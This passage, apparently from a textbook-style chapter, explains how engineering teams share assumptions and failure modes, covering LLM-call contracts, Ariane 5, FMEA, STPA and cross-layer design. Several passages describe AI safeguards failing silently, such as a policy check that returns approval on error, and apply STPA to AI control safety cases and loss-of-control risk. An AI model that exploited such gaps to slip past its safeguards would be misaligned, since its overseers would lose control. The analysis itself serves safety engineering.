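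Without the assumption that parts fail independently, it may be impossible to guarantee any success rate above zero. For example, if a job needs four parts that each work 75% of the time, their failures could fall on separate cases and spoil every one. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range of possible success rates by measuring how often the parts succeed together. For one four-stage system, adding four such measurements to an initial ten raised the guaranteed rate from about 25% to 41%.

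### Ariane 5 and assumptions that travel with a part

The rule for replacing a part compares an old part with a new one in the same surroundings. When a part is reused in different surroundings, engineers need to check whether its assumptions still hold. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes how a rocket was lost because one of a reused part's assumptions no longer held. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence of its maiden flight, Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded.

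Ariane 5's inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's motion, contained an alignment routine from Ariane 4. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff because Ariane 4 had required it, though Ariane 5 did not. One of the routine's values depended on horizontal velocity, which built up much faster on Ariane 5's trajectory. *The Ariane 5 Failure* explains that the value exceeded the bounds engineers had planned for Ariane 4.

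The software tried to convert this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The conversion failed, and the unit shut down as its designers had specified. The backup was identical and failed for the same reason. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) describes the two failures as simultaneous.

The routine's precondition was that the value would fit into 16 bits, which held on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. According to btw.media, the specification of the inertial system left out Ariane 5's trajectory data, and the tests of the complete control loop used simulated outputs instead of the real units. Even extensive testing of the routine against that specification could have missed the fault.

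Car makers reuse parts constantly, so ISO 26262, their standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a part made without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier must deliver the part with a written list of its assumptions about the vehicle, such as how quickly another system will react to a warning. The company that builds the part into a car must then confirm that these assumptions hold there. If one doesn't, somebody has to change the part or the car.

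Such a document could have given the Ariane 5 engineers a limit to compare with the new trajectory. It would have helped only if the original designers had recognised the limit as an assumption about the rocket and someone had made the comparison. Kästner and colleagues recommend a similar record for learned components. Even where no one can define a correct output, developers can write down what a model is for and what they assumed when they chose its training data.

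### Contracts around language-model calls

Weng and colleagues measured how well existing programs meet the contracts they need, using 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so they had one AI agent describe each call's job without describing how the code did it. A second agent, which never saw the code, derived the constraints that the job required, and a third extracted the constraints actually in the code. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments to check the work.

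The program ran checks both before and after 82% of the calls. Only 5.3% of the calls met every expected constraint, and the typical call met a third of the constraints. In most shortfalls, a check covered some values or paths through the program but not others.

Programs usually checked the form of a reply but not its meaning. STORM, a research assistant, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No." as the answer. It rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies "no" in lower case or refuses to answer. Another 268 constraints, such as limits on the length of a list, appeared only in the prompt, although code could have checked them.

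An interface can also hide failures. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safeguard that asks a model whether an action complies with a policy. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the safeguard returns an ordinary approval. Two later guards would stop the action if they received an error, but they receive the approval instead. The shop's retriever contract requires an error code for this reason.

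The 5.3% figure makes the situation look worse than it is, because a call counts as failing if it misses any expected constraint, and other analysts might have listed slightly different ones. Weng and colleagues then looked for gaps that could lead to unauthorised actions, injected content or loss of service, and found that the missing constraint mattered in 114 of 1,697 cases, or 7%. That figure excludes silent degradation, where a gap only makes answers worse. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped the original failure for all 38 problems they could trigger, and closed every variant they knew of for 23 of them.

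*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) tests contracts that control an agent while it works. The system, ContrAgent, checks each action before the agent carries it out. A contract can limit single actions, such as by forbidding refunds above $42, and can also set their order, such as by requiring an approval before any refund. When something goes wrong, ContrAgent reports whether the agent broke its guarantee or an assumption about its surroundings failed, so an engineer knows where to look.

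ContrAgent was compared with other methods on simulated customer service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The written procedures permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| Second model judges each action | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
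| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, but ContrAgent still blocked 98%. A contract in code can therefore keep working after a change of model that would make a prompt-based procedure unreliable.

This benchmark suits contracts well because it supplies each procedure as an explicit set of conditions. Most companies would first have to turn a vague policy into such conditions. ContrAgent also missed unsafe behaviour in another test because it can't judge meaning. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software they built on, so an independent test would be useful.

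### How contracts fail

People can't write an assumption into a contract if they don't know they are making it. Werner Damm, an early champion of contracts, listed "unspecified assumptions" among the disturbances that send large design projects back to earlier stages (quoted in Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023). Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, note that interfaces are rarely fully specified and that people often need information the description leaves out. A good remedy is the method Weng and colleagues used, in which someone who hasn't read the code writes the contract that the part's job requires, and the team compares it with the existing contract. Someone who reads the code first tends to repeat its omissions. Some assumptions will still emerge only after an incident, and the team should then add a clause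 for each one.

A clause can also go out of date, as Sentry's manually maintained list of exempt regions did. In the retriever's contract, the score range is the clause most likely to do so, because it applies to only one encoder version. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes keeping limits that change often in a separate file with its own version number, so a team can update them without reopening the whole contract. The software should also not start if the file is for a different encoder. Where possible, a program should generate the numbers from the running system's settings, since people forget to copy them.

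Some checks exist but have no effect. In one browser agent that Weng and colleagues tested, the policy component refused an action in every run, but the code that carried out actions never read the decision. Other checks covered only the main path through a program. The surest way to find out whether a check works is to break its rule on purpose. Once a week, the shop could send the retriever a question with the wrong version label, by every route that real questions take, and raise an alarm if no error comes back. For checks that need people, such as the relevance sample, the contract should set a date when the promise lapses unless somebody has renewed the measurement.

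Even an accurate contract can't stop people from relying on behaviour it doesn't specify. Hyrum's law, an observation by the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is that once an interface has enough users, every observable behaviour will have someone who depends on it. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) treats agents as equivalent with respect to a contract if they all satisfy it, but their users may notice other differences.

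Learned components make hidden coupling harder to prevent because they pick up regularities that nobody decided to use. For example, the retriever's contract does not specify the order of passages. If the best passage always comes first, the language model will probably learn to favour the first passage, and a new ranking method could then make its answers worse without violating the contract. The retriever team can prevent this by shuffling the passages during the language model's training and tests. If shuffling makes the answers worse, the order carries useful information, and the team should add it to the contract and give notice before changing it.

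## Sharing assumptions and failure modes between teams

The shop's returns staff and the output checker's team each know only half of what a contract for the date rule would have to state, so neither could write it without talking to the other. Field studies of engineers show that such gaps are common, and there are several procedures for closing them.

### Conway's law

Melvin Conway, a computer programmer, argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that an organisation designing a system will produce a design that copies its own communication structure. Two parts fit together only if their designers agree on how, which they can't do if they never talk. In the shop, the encoder and index teams each talk to the retriever's team but not to each other, and the assistant likewise has nothing that keeps the encoder and the index on the same version.

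Conway wanted to explain why large systems, such as the military information systems of his day, tended to fall apart during development. Designers who realise that a system will be large come under pressure to put too many people on it. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six people form 15 pairs and sixty form 1,770. Managers then have to restrict who talks to whom so that people can get work done. If staff talk only to their own managers and direct reports, most pairs never talk, and the system ends up as fragmented as the organisation.

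He advised organising design work around who needs to communicate. He noted that who needs to communicate depends on the current design, and that the first design is almost never the best, so the organisation has to be able to change along with the design.

Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. A computing magazine published it instead, and Fred Brooks later named the idea Conway's law in his book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Other researchers have since compared designs with the conversations among the people who made them.

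### Missed conversations about an aircraft engine

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) examines how Pratt & Whitney developed the PW4098, a large commercial aircraft engine. The engine had 54 components, grouped into eight systems, and each component had its own design team.

The researchers asked experts which components depended on each other, for example because one passed heat or vibration to another. The experts listed 569 of these design interfaces and rated how critical each was. The researchers then asked the teams whom they had gone to for technical information during detailed design, and compared the matrix of these requests with the matrix of design interfaces.

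| | Team asked the other for information | Team did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Experts listed a design interface | 349 | 220 |
| Experts listed none | 74 | 2,219 |

For 39% of the known interfaces, the dependent team had not asked the other team for anything. When the two teams belonged to different groups, the figure was 52%.

Many of these gaps did little harm. The engine was based on an earlier one, so some dimensions were not supposed to change, and teams within a group often heard about changes through a third team. Teams also missed fewer of the critical interfaces (28%) than of the minor ones (47%). But for interfaces between groups, Sosa and colleagues found no significant evidence that teams missed fewer of the critical ones. Engineers later said they had mistaken many of these critical interfaces for minor ones.

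Teams working on different systems twice overlooked a critical interface, which put excessive loads on parts of the engine and caused major setbacks. Engineers found one problem in early development tests and had to redesign components and rebuild the test engines. They found the other only after the first engines had entered service, when it cost far more to fix.

Some of the 74 conversations without a listed interface took place because engineers remembered earlier engines and suspected an undocumented dependency, and they were often right. The shop could look for such dependencies with little effort by asking each team whom it went to for technical help last month. If two teams talk regularly but the dependency matrix has a 0 for that pair, somebody should ask them why.

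Sosa and colleagues studied one engine at one company, and they claim only an association between interfaces and conversations. Their results also complicate a simple reading of Conway's law. Interfaces and conversations both cluster within groups, and after allowing for this, the researchers found that the two matched better across group boundaries than expected. Engineers sought each other out across those boundaries, but not often enough to cover every interface.

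### What programming interfaces leave out

Software teams can lose touch with each other because their interfaces work well. *How a Good Software Practice Thwarts Collaboration* (de Souza, Redmiles and colleagues, 2004) describes a project at a large American software company. One researcher spent 11 weeks there, observing five teams with a total staff of 57 and conducting 15 interviews.

The company followed Parnas's principle of information hiding. Its server team offered services to the client team through application programming interfaces (APIs), sets of functions that other programs can call. The people who would build, use and test an API met to review its design. The server team's architect then supplied a dummy version, which had the right functions but almost no code implementing them, so that the client team could start work immediately.

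The two teams worked in parallel, as intended, but had so many problems combining their code that they added a "pre-integration" period before the next official integration. The APIs kept changing after the reviews. Sometimes the client team heard about a change but had to wait for the new version, and sometimes other teams that used the same API did not hear about the change.

Developers also lost track of who was on the other side of an interface. Managers paired each API's builder with a user, but some builders didn't know who their counterpart was, and some users kept quiet because they didn't want to pester anyone. Two teams didn't realise they both relied on the same component from a third team, and did overlapping work until one engineer noticed.

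De Souza and colleagues proposed a "social call graph" to help with this. Programs can already list which pieces of code call which others, and adding who wrote each piece shows which developers depend on each other. A tool could then alert developers when an interface changes, but not when a change stays hidden behind it. The tool would miss dependencies like the one between the shop's encoder and index, which never call each other.

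*On The Roles of APIs* (Souza and Redmiles, 2009), a later paper based on two development teams, again describes APIs as both contracts and boundaries. An API gives developers something specific to discuss and also limits what they think they need to discuss.

Teams that build machine-learning products can also misunderstand each other about data and models. Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations, most of them outside the largest technology companies. In one organisation, the product team and the model team had different assumptions about the model's inputs, and discovered this only late in the project, after a lot of back and forth. Elsewhere, the owners of a data source changed its format or meaning without notice, and the model team had no check to detect the change. Labelling companies that received the same vague specification disagreed widely on the labels. The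 word "performance" also caused confusion, because data scientists used it to mean accuracy and many engineers took it to mean response time.

Often nobody was responsible for checking that the whole product worked. Several model teams considered their job done once they had delivered a model and measured its accuracy, and in several organisations the product team had no plan for testing the complete system either. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry (measurements from the product in use), so the others would have struggled to notice silent degradation.

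These are people's accounts of their own difficulties, so they don't show how often such misunderstandings led to failures. In several organisations the researchers could speak to only one person. They sent a draft to everyone they had interviewed, and the ten who commented broadly agreed with it.

### Details shared on purpose

Some teams respond by showing each other what an interface would normally hide. For *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations. In ordinary software projects, designers specify what users will see and engineers build it. The interviews suggest this division works badly for AI products, because users' needs also affect what the training data should contain.

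One AI team developed detailed categories for media content and then asked a designer to fit them into a voice assistant. The categories meant little to users and didn't match the labels already on the screen, so the designer had to ask for extensive rework, including retraining the model. At another organisation, designers had to invite themselves to the session where experts labelled the training data.

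Subramonyam and colleagues use the term "leaky abstractions" for the low-level or unfinished details that teams share to get around this problem. Some designers showed engineers raw user data and worked with them to write profiles of typical users. This helped the engineers think about what the training data had to cover.

Johan's napkin was a leaky abstraction too. It did damage because nobody recorded who had copied the drawing, so nobody told those people when the layout changed. Teams can safely share much more than their interfaces expose if anyone who starts to rely on a detail tells its owner. The evidence that sharing details improves products is thin, since it consists of practitioners' accounts of what helped them, with no comparison group.

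### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a long-established way to collect what different teams know about failures. Car makers and aerospace companies have used it for decades. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. List the parts and what each must do.
2. For each part, list its failure modes, which are the ways it could fail to do that.
3. For each failure mode, write down the probable cause, the effect on the rest of the system, and any existing check that would catch it.
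4. Rate its severity (S), how often it occurs (O) and how hard it is to detect (D), each from 1 to 10.
5. Multiply the ratings, deal with the highest results first, and rate those failure modes again after the repair.

The product S × O × D is called the risk priority number, and it can depend heavily on which teams take part in the analysis. Suppose the output checker's team, working alone, considers what happens when the checker is slow. A late answer seems harmless, so the team rates it 2 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 7 for detection, which gives 70. If the language-model team joins the analysis, it can point out that the assistant releases replies unchecked after two seconds. The severity then rises to 7 and the risk priority number to 245.

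A catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, less than a frequent nuisance that scores 3 × 5 × 4 = 60. So it is sensible to discuss every failure rated 9 or 10 for severity, whatever its overall score.

If each of the shop's six parts has eight failure modes and each mode takes ten minutes to analyze, the analysis takes eight hours. With one person from each team present, that is 48 person-hours. Teams under pressure save time by copying the table from an earlier product. Ratings then often stay the same after an incident, or many of their products fall just below the number at which the company requires action.

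Companies have used FMEA for a long time, which shows that they find it practical. This is weaker evidence that the method prevents failures, because the same companies also test and inspect their products thoroughly. Teams using FMEA consider one failing part at a time, so they can miss accidents in which every part works as its team intended.

### Following one refund through STPA

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on 27 programs with John Knight, developed a method that does cover such accidents. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats a system as a hierarchy of controllers, each of which sends control actions to the process below it and receives feedback. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that these actions and feedback keep the system in a safe state. A controller can cause an accident without breaking down if it acts on an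 incorrect model of the process.

An analysis of the shop's tool runner would begin with losses, the outcomes the shop wants to avoid. These include the shop losing money and customers not receiving money they are owed.

The next step is to identify hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. Here the hazard is that the shop has refunded more than the customer paid. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, here that total refunds for an order must never exceed its price.

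The analysts then draw the control structure. This is the part that matters for refunds:

| Controller | Control action | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Requests a refund | Confirmation from the tool runner |
| Output checker | Approves or blocks the request | The tool runner's log of past refunds |
| Tool runner | Pays the refund through the order system | Notice that the payment has cleared |

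After that, they ask how each control action could be unsafe. STPA has four standard categories, which the table applies to paying a refund.

| Category | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't act when it should | The tool runner doesn't pay a refund that the shop owes |
| It acts when it shouldn't | The tool runner pays a refund for an order it has already refunded |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The tool runner pays before the checker has decided |
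| It stops too soon or continues too long | None, because a refund is a single payment |

The last step is to work out causal scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. In the second row, for example, the tool runner refunds the same order twice. A customer returns a $40 lamp, and the language model requests a refund. The checker approves it and the tool runner sends the payment, but the bank takes 30 seconds to clear it. After ten seconds without a confirmation, the language model sends the request again. The checker looks in the log, where the tool runner records a refund only once the payment has cleared. It finds no earlier refund and approves the second request, so the customer receives $80. The $50 limit on the tool runner's account doesn't block the second payment, because it applies to each payment separately.

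Every part worked as its team had designed it. The language-model team had assumed that a request had failed if no confirmation arrived within ten seconds. The checker's team had assumed that the log included every refund already under way. The tool runner's team could have told them that both assumptions were wrong, but it didn't know anyone was relying on them.

The dependency matrix already showed that the checker relies on the log, but STPA also shows why two requests would arrive so close together. The tool runner's team could fix the problem by recording each refund when the payment starts and refusing a second request for the same order while the first is pending.

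STPA takes longer than a meeting about what might go wrong. If the whole assistant has 12 control actions, the analysts have 48 combinations to consider, and each unsafe one may have several scenarios. They also need people from every team, because the official diagram won't include the ten-second retry. An analysis done for show tends to list unsafe actions that merely restate the requirements, such as "the tool runner pays an incorrect refund", and scenarios that end with "software error". If no team has discovered an assumption and nobody has changed the design, the analysis was probably wasted.

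### STPA applied to frontier AI

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, have published frameworks that define dangerous capabilities and the safeguards these require. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) observes that the companies don't describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards. He applied STPA to a scenario from Korbak and colleagues' *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, which is about safeguards meant to hold even if an AI model tries to get around them.

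Mylius derived a list of unsafe control actions and concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. He recommends using it to supplement capability thresholds, model evaluations and emergency procedures, or to check how much they cover.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies the method to the risk that people lose control of an AI system. One of its safety constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A company could violate this constraint without any team making an obvious mistake. For example, one team might measure a model's capabilities, and another might choose safeguards to match. If a product team later gave the model a new tool, the model could become more capable than those safeguards were designed to handle.

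Both papers make a good case that STPA identifies hazards worth examining, but finding more possible causes does not necessarily reduce failures. A useful experiment would give several groups the same system, containing hazards known only to the experimenters. Some groups would use STPA and others FMEA or open discussion for the same number of hours, and the experimenters would count how many of those hazards each group found.

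### An assumption register

Xing and Lin urge teams that work on different layers to agree on their design assumptions, potential failure modes and risk models, but don't explain how. One simple method is an assumption register, a table that all the teams can edit. A contract covers the interface between particular parts, while a register can also hold assumptions about suppliers, company policies and people.

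Each row has an owner, which should be the team whose decisions could make the assumption false. These are three entries for the shop, written after the tool runner's repair:

| Assumption | Owner | Who relies on it | Signal that it has failed | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log includes every refund from the moment the payment starts | Tool runner team | Output checker team | The order system's daily report shows two refunds for one order | 2 October 2026 |
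| The tool runner answers every refund request within ten seconds, even if the payment is still pending | Tool runner team | Language-model team | Any answer takes more than ten seconds | 5 October 2026 |
| Customers have 30 days to return an order | Returns staff | Output checker team, for its date rule | A nightly program finds a different number on the published returns page | 6 October 2026 |

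Before changing anything, a team looks up the assumptions it owns and contacts everyone who relies on them. A signal that an assumption may have broken should go to its owner and to the teams that rely on it, because those teams may need to stop something. Some assumptions, such as the one at AI companies that reward code never receives a model's reasoning, could be broken by many teams. These still need one named owner, or each team will expect another to check.

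Finding a signal is usually the hardest part. The first signal in the table appears only after the shop has paid twice, so it would be better to compare the log with the order system every few minutes. If a team can't think of any signal, somebody has to check the assumption by hand, and the date in the last column matters more.

Checking a register of 60 assumptions every quarter takes 15 hours at 15 minutes per assumption, plus the time to build the signals. A bigger concern is that people will trust the register too much. Pratt & Whitney had a shared document of component requirements, which teams updated regularly, partly to encourage them to talk across groups. Sosa and colleagues describe two cases in which teams kept to the written requirements and saw no need to meet. The teams missed loads passing between their components that weren't in the document, and these caused problems later.

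A neglected register often has the same date in every row, because somebody updated them all in one afternoon. It may also name owners who have left the company. A manager can test a register by choosing five rows at random and asking each owner for the result of the latest check. The case for registers rests mainly on incidents that a register might have prevented, such as the napkin incident. The Pratt & Whitney example shows that a document can discourage the conversations it was meant to start.

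### A shared list of failure modes

An engineer dealing with a fault at night needs to know what symptoms another team's failures cause. If the index is out of date, for instance, the assistant writes fluent answers about the wrong product, and the language-model team will probably suspect its own model. A shared list could include this symptom, with the probable cause, the quickest check (comparing the version labels of the encoder and the index) and the person to call.

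Each team can start by describing three ways its part fails without reporting an error, since failures that report an error are easier to trace. The descriptions should use words that every team understands the same way, so "slow" or "inaccurate" is better than "poor performance".

Starting the list takes each team about an hour, and adding to it takes a few minutes after each incident. The list becomes useless if it grows to hundreds of entries that nobody can search, or if teams fill it by pasting in their FMEA tables. The clearest sign that this has happened is that engineers solve an incident from scratch and later discover that the list already had the answer. Recording how often on-call engineers found the right entry would give some evidence of the list's value. But the list can only shorten the search for a cause, and wouldn't help anyone notice silent degradation sooner.

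### Joint incident reviews

After the double refund, each team could review its own part and find nothing wrong. The language-model team would see a retry that worked as designed, and the tool runner's team would see two approved requests and a slow bank. In a joint incident review, people from every team involved go through the same timeline together. Four questions are particularly useful:

- Which assumption turned out to be false?
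- Who relied on it, and did its owner know?
- What signal should have revealed the problem earlier?
- Who else relies on the same assumption?

Teams can easily skip the fourth question once they have solved the immediate problem. If the language model also resends requests for gift cards after ten seconds, the shop may be issuing those twice as well. The review should end with a specific change to the design, a test, a contract or the register, with a named owner and a deadline.

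People will hold back information if they expect blame, so the person leading the review should come from a team that wasn't involved. A 90-minute meeting of six people takes nine person-hours, and preparing the timeline can take another day. The shop should therefore reserve joint reviews for incidents that crossed a boundary between teams, including near misses.

Reviews have become a formality when they conclude that teams should "communicate better", or when the actions they assigned are still open months later. The simplest test of a review is whether the same assumption fails again, as happened when Anthropic's reward code gained access to reasoning in several generations of models. Little evidence shows that seeing both sides of a boundary helps. Anthropic's automated reviewer found the caching bug that way, but it is a program, so its success is limited evidence that meetings between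 teams would help.

### System-level tests that all teams own

The shop can also test its teams' shared assumptions on the complete assistant before each release. Suppose it keeps 300 recorded conversations with known correct outcomes, and each team contributes 50 that depend on its own part. One would be the return of the $40 lamp when the bank takes 30 seconds to respond. No team may release a new version of its part until the whole assistant passes these tests with that version in place.

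When teams share ownership of a task, it can easily happen that nobody does it, as Nahar and colleagues found with system testing. The teams could take turns naming one engineer each week to investigate every failed test and decide which team must act. That engineer also learns how the other parts work, which may be as valuable as the tests.

False alarms are the main cost. If each conversation has a 0.1% chance of failing for no good reason, perhaps because the language model phrased a correct answer unusually, the chance that at least one of the 300 does so is:

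1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

If six teams each release twice a week, false alarms will delay about three of their 12 weekly releases. Engineers soon learn to rerun the tests until they pass, and then do the same when the failure is real. Growing numbers of reruns and switched-off tests are warning signs that this has happened. Rerunning only the failed conversation, and requiring it to pass three times in a row, removes most of the false alarms and still catches faults that appear every time.

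The evidence for such tests comes mostly from people who chose to adopt them. The client and server teams that de Souza and colleagues observed began combining their code earlier after a bad experience, but the study doesn't measure whether the next integration went better. In the interviews by Nahar and colleagues, organisations strongly endorsed the systems they had built for monitoring and experimenting with their products in use, but their investment in those systems may have biased their judgement.

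The shop could collect better evidence by having an engineer inject a known fault into a test copy of the assistant once a month, without telling the other teams which fault it is. The teams could then use the share of these faults that the tests catch to measure how much protection they are getting, and add a new conversation to the tests for each fault missed.

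## Deciding whether to keep, move or open a boundary

If the same two parts keep failing together despite contracts and joint reviews, the boundary between them may be in the wrong place. Some engineers then favour cross-layer design, in which layers can access or adjust what their interfaces normally hide. They argue that rigid boundaries hide the dependencies along which failures spread. Defenders of modularity reply that boundaries let a team change one part without understanding all the others.

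### Sharing information, sharing control and removing a boundary

People use "opening a boundary" for three different changes. In the shop's assistant, they would look like this:

- Sharing information: the retriever tells the language model how old each passage is, and each team still decides how its own part behaves.
- Sharing control: the output checker can make the retriever return ten passages instead of five whenever it blocks too many replies.
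- Removing the boundary: engineers merge the retriever and the language model into one part, which they train and release as a unit.

Sharing information creates a new dependency, because the language model may come to rely on the dates, but the teams can write that dependency into a contract. Sharing control lets a fault in the checker make the retriever worse. Merging the two parts means nobody can test or replace either one separately. A team that needs to see more of another part doesn't necessarily need to control it or merge with it.

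### Near-decomposable systems

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains when people can study the parts of a system separately. Simon imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Well-insulated walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm after several hours, though the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

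Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. This rate is large for neighbours in the same room, and no larger than some small number ε for cubicles in different rooms. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. He said that each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is then enough to describe the building.

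The first property lets a team test its part separately. The second allows a narrow interface, since the other parts need only a summary. Both are approximations that get worse as ε grows. The shop's encoder and index don't have these properties, because a new encoder makes all 40,000 stored vectors obsolete at once. In Simon's terms, they are two cubicles in one room, but the shop has separated them as if they were different rooms.

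Simon also told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, the unfinished piece on the bench falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, while Hora builds stable groups of ten parts and combines them. Simon estimated that, with a 1% chance of interruption for each part added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. An exact count of the parts each man has to add gives about 2,000 times, so Hora's method is still far faster.

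An AI company might be interrupted when a provider withdraws a model. A company with separate parts has to replace and retest one of them, while a company that trained all its parts together may have to repeat much of the training. The difference is smaller than in the parable, because retraining rarely starts from scratch.

### Cross-layer shortcuts in wireless networks

Wireless engineers had a similar argument in the early 2000s. The internet's layers hide radio signals from the software that chooses routes, and many researchers proposed letting the layers adapt to each other. *A cautionary perspective on cross-layer design* (Kawadia and Kumar, 2005) warned that such shortcuts can interact in ways their designers didn't foresee.

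In one simulation, radios adjusted their speed to the strength of the signal. They sent 11 megabits a second to a receiver less than 100 metres away, but only 2 megabits at 200 to 250 metres. The routing software chose the path with the fewest hops, which meant long, slow hops. Along a line of 18 radios, data arrived at 226 kilobits a second. When the radios could use only the highest speed, long hops were impossible, and the rate rose to 455 kilobits. With 50 radios in random positions, the same restriction raised the rate from 349 to 583.

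Another simulation had two feedback loops. Every 15 seconds, each radio adjusted its power to reach a target number of neighbours. Every 90 seconds, a second loop changed that target according to how much data was getting through. More power connected the network but also caused more interference, so the second loop lowered the target until the network became disconnected again, and the cycle repeated. Kawadia and Kumar had made the second loop slower to follow a recommendation from control theory for two loops that affect the same quantity.

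Kawadia and Kumar admit that they contrived these scenarios to produce bad results, and that the routing rule may have contributed more to those results than the adjustable speed did. The simulations show that sensible shortcuts can do harm, but not how often they do. They also cite a theorem that, under typical conditions, cross-layer design can improve a wireless network's capacity only by a constant factor, however large the network grows. That improvement can still be valuable, and no such theorem limits the benefit for AI systems.

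Kawadia and Kumar's longer-term objection, that shortcuts lead to "spaghetti design", applies more directly to AI systems. Each shortcut rules out others that would interfere with it. After enough shortcuts, an engineer who wants to improve one layer has to consider all the other layers, and may have to replace the whole system.

### Xing and Lin's five remedies

Xing and Lin argue that AI systems need coordination across layers, because making each layer reliable is no longer enough. They propose five remedies.

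| Remedy | Proposal | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency mapping | Trace what each layer relies on and the paths a failure could take | Information |
| Feedback | Upper layers report a model's poor performance, which may prompt retraining, and lower layers adapt to corrections from above | Information, and often control |
| Shared monitoring | Look for related anomalies in several layers, such as data drift that lowers a model's confidence and then changes its decisions | Information |
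| Redundancy across layers | Have an agent confirm its conclusions by independent methods | Information |
| Checkpoints | Stop a planner from using a model's output until it passes a robustness check, and otherwise ask a person or use a fallback | Control over a single output |

The chapter presents these as open research problems and reports no experiments. Other work partly supports some of them. For example, Paul and Nandy tested quality checks, which are a kind of checkpoint. Xing and Lin acknowledge that redundancy uses a lot of computing power and energy, so they suggest reducing it when the risk is low. The safeguards would then depend on the risk estimate, and if that estimate were too low, the system would drop checks it needed.

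Kawadia and Kumar's warning applies most directly to the feedback mechanisms. Suppose the shop's retriever ignores passages with a similarity score below 0.60, and two teams each add a program that adjusts this minimum every night. The language-model team's program lowers it by 0.05 if more than 10% of questions went unanswered. The checker team's program raises it by 0.05 if the checker blocked more than 5% of replies.

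| Minimum score | Questions unanswered | Replies blocked | Adjustment that night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12% | 3% | Down to 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 8% | 7% | Up to 0.60 |

The minimum changes every night, so customers who ask the same question on successive days may get different answers. Each team sees its own program working as intended. Running one program only once a week would make the changes rarer but wouldn't end them, because neither value meets both targets. Somebody has to decide which target to relax. The shop should give one team control of the setting and send that team the other's measurements.

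Sentry's blocklist, a feedback mechanism of this kind, turned a minor slowdown into an outage. Before adding feedback, engineers can use the dependency matrix A to check for new loops. If the i-th diagonal entry of Aⁿ is above zero, part i depends on itself through a loop of n steps. Kawadia and Kumar recommend drawing a similar graph of the settings themselves, and say that every loop whose steps run at similar speeds needs a proof of stability. Few AI teams could supply such a proof, so a person should approve any retraining prompted by feedback from another layer.

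### Training parts together

The best argument for opening boundaries is that parts can work better when they learn together. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, Song, Long and Chang (2026) trained two parts of a question-answering system, the reranker, which reorders the retrieved documents, and the language model that writes the answer. Both parts shared a reward of 1 if the final answer contained the correct one and 0 otherwise. The researchers then replaced each trained part with its standard version. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions.

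| Reranker | Language model | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 65.83 | 63.21 |
| Jointly trained | Standard | 66.26 | 62.46 |
| Standard | Jointly trained | 70.12 | 69.77 |
| Jointly trained | Jointly trained | 71.26 | 72.49 |

These are the four runs that the swap test needs. On PopQA, the two changes add a total of 4.7 points when made separately and 5.4 when made together, so the parts remain nearly separable. On Natural Questions, they add 5.8 points separately and 9.3 together, so about 3.5 points depend on having both trained parts. Most of the benefit comes from the trained language model and remains when the standard reranker is restored.

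Training only the language model gave 66.54% on PopQA, and training only the reranker gave 66.19%. Song and colleagues did not train both parts separately and then combine them, so part of the gain from joint training may come from training two parts instead of one.

Joint training also removed a hidden dependency on the order of the documents. When the researchers shuffled them, the jointly trained model's score on Natural Questions barely changed, from 72.46% to 72.10%, while a rival model's score fell from 64.45% to 61.49%. But Song and colleagues note that a model less sensitive to the ranking also benefits less from a better reranker, so a team that later improved the reranker might gain little.

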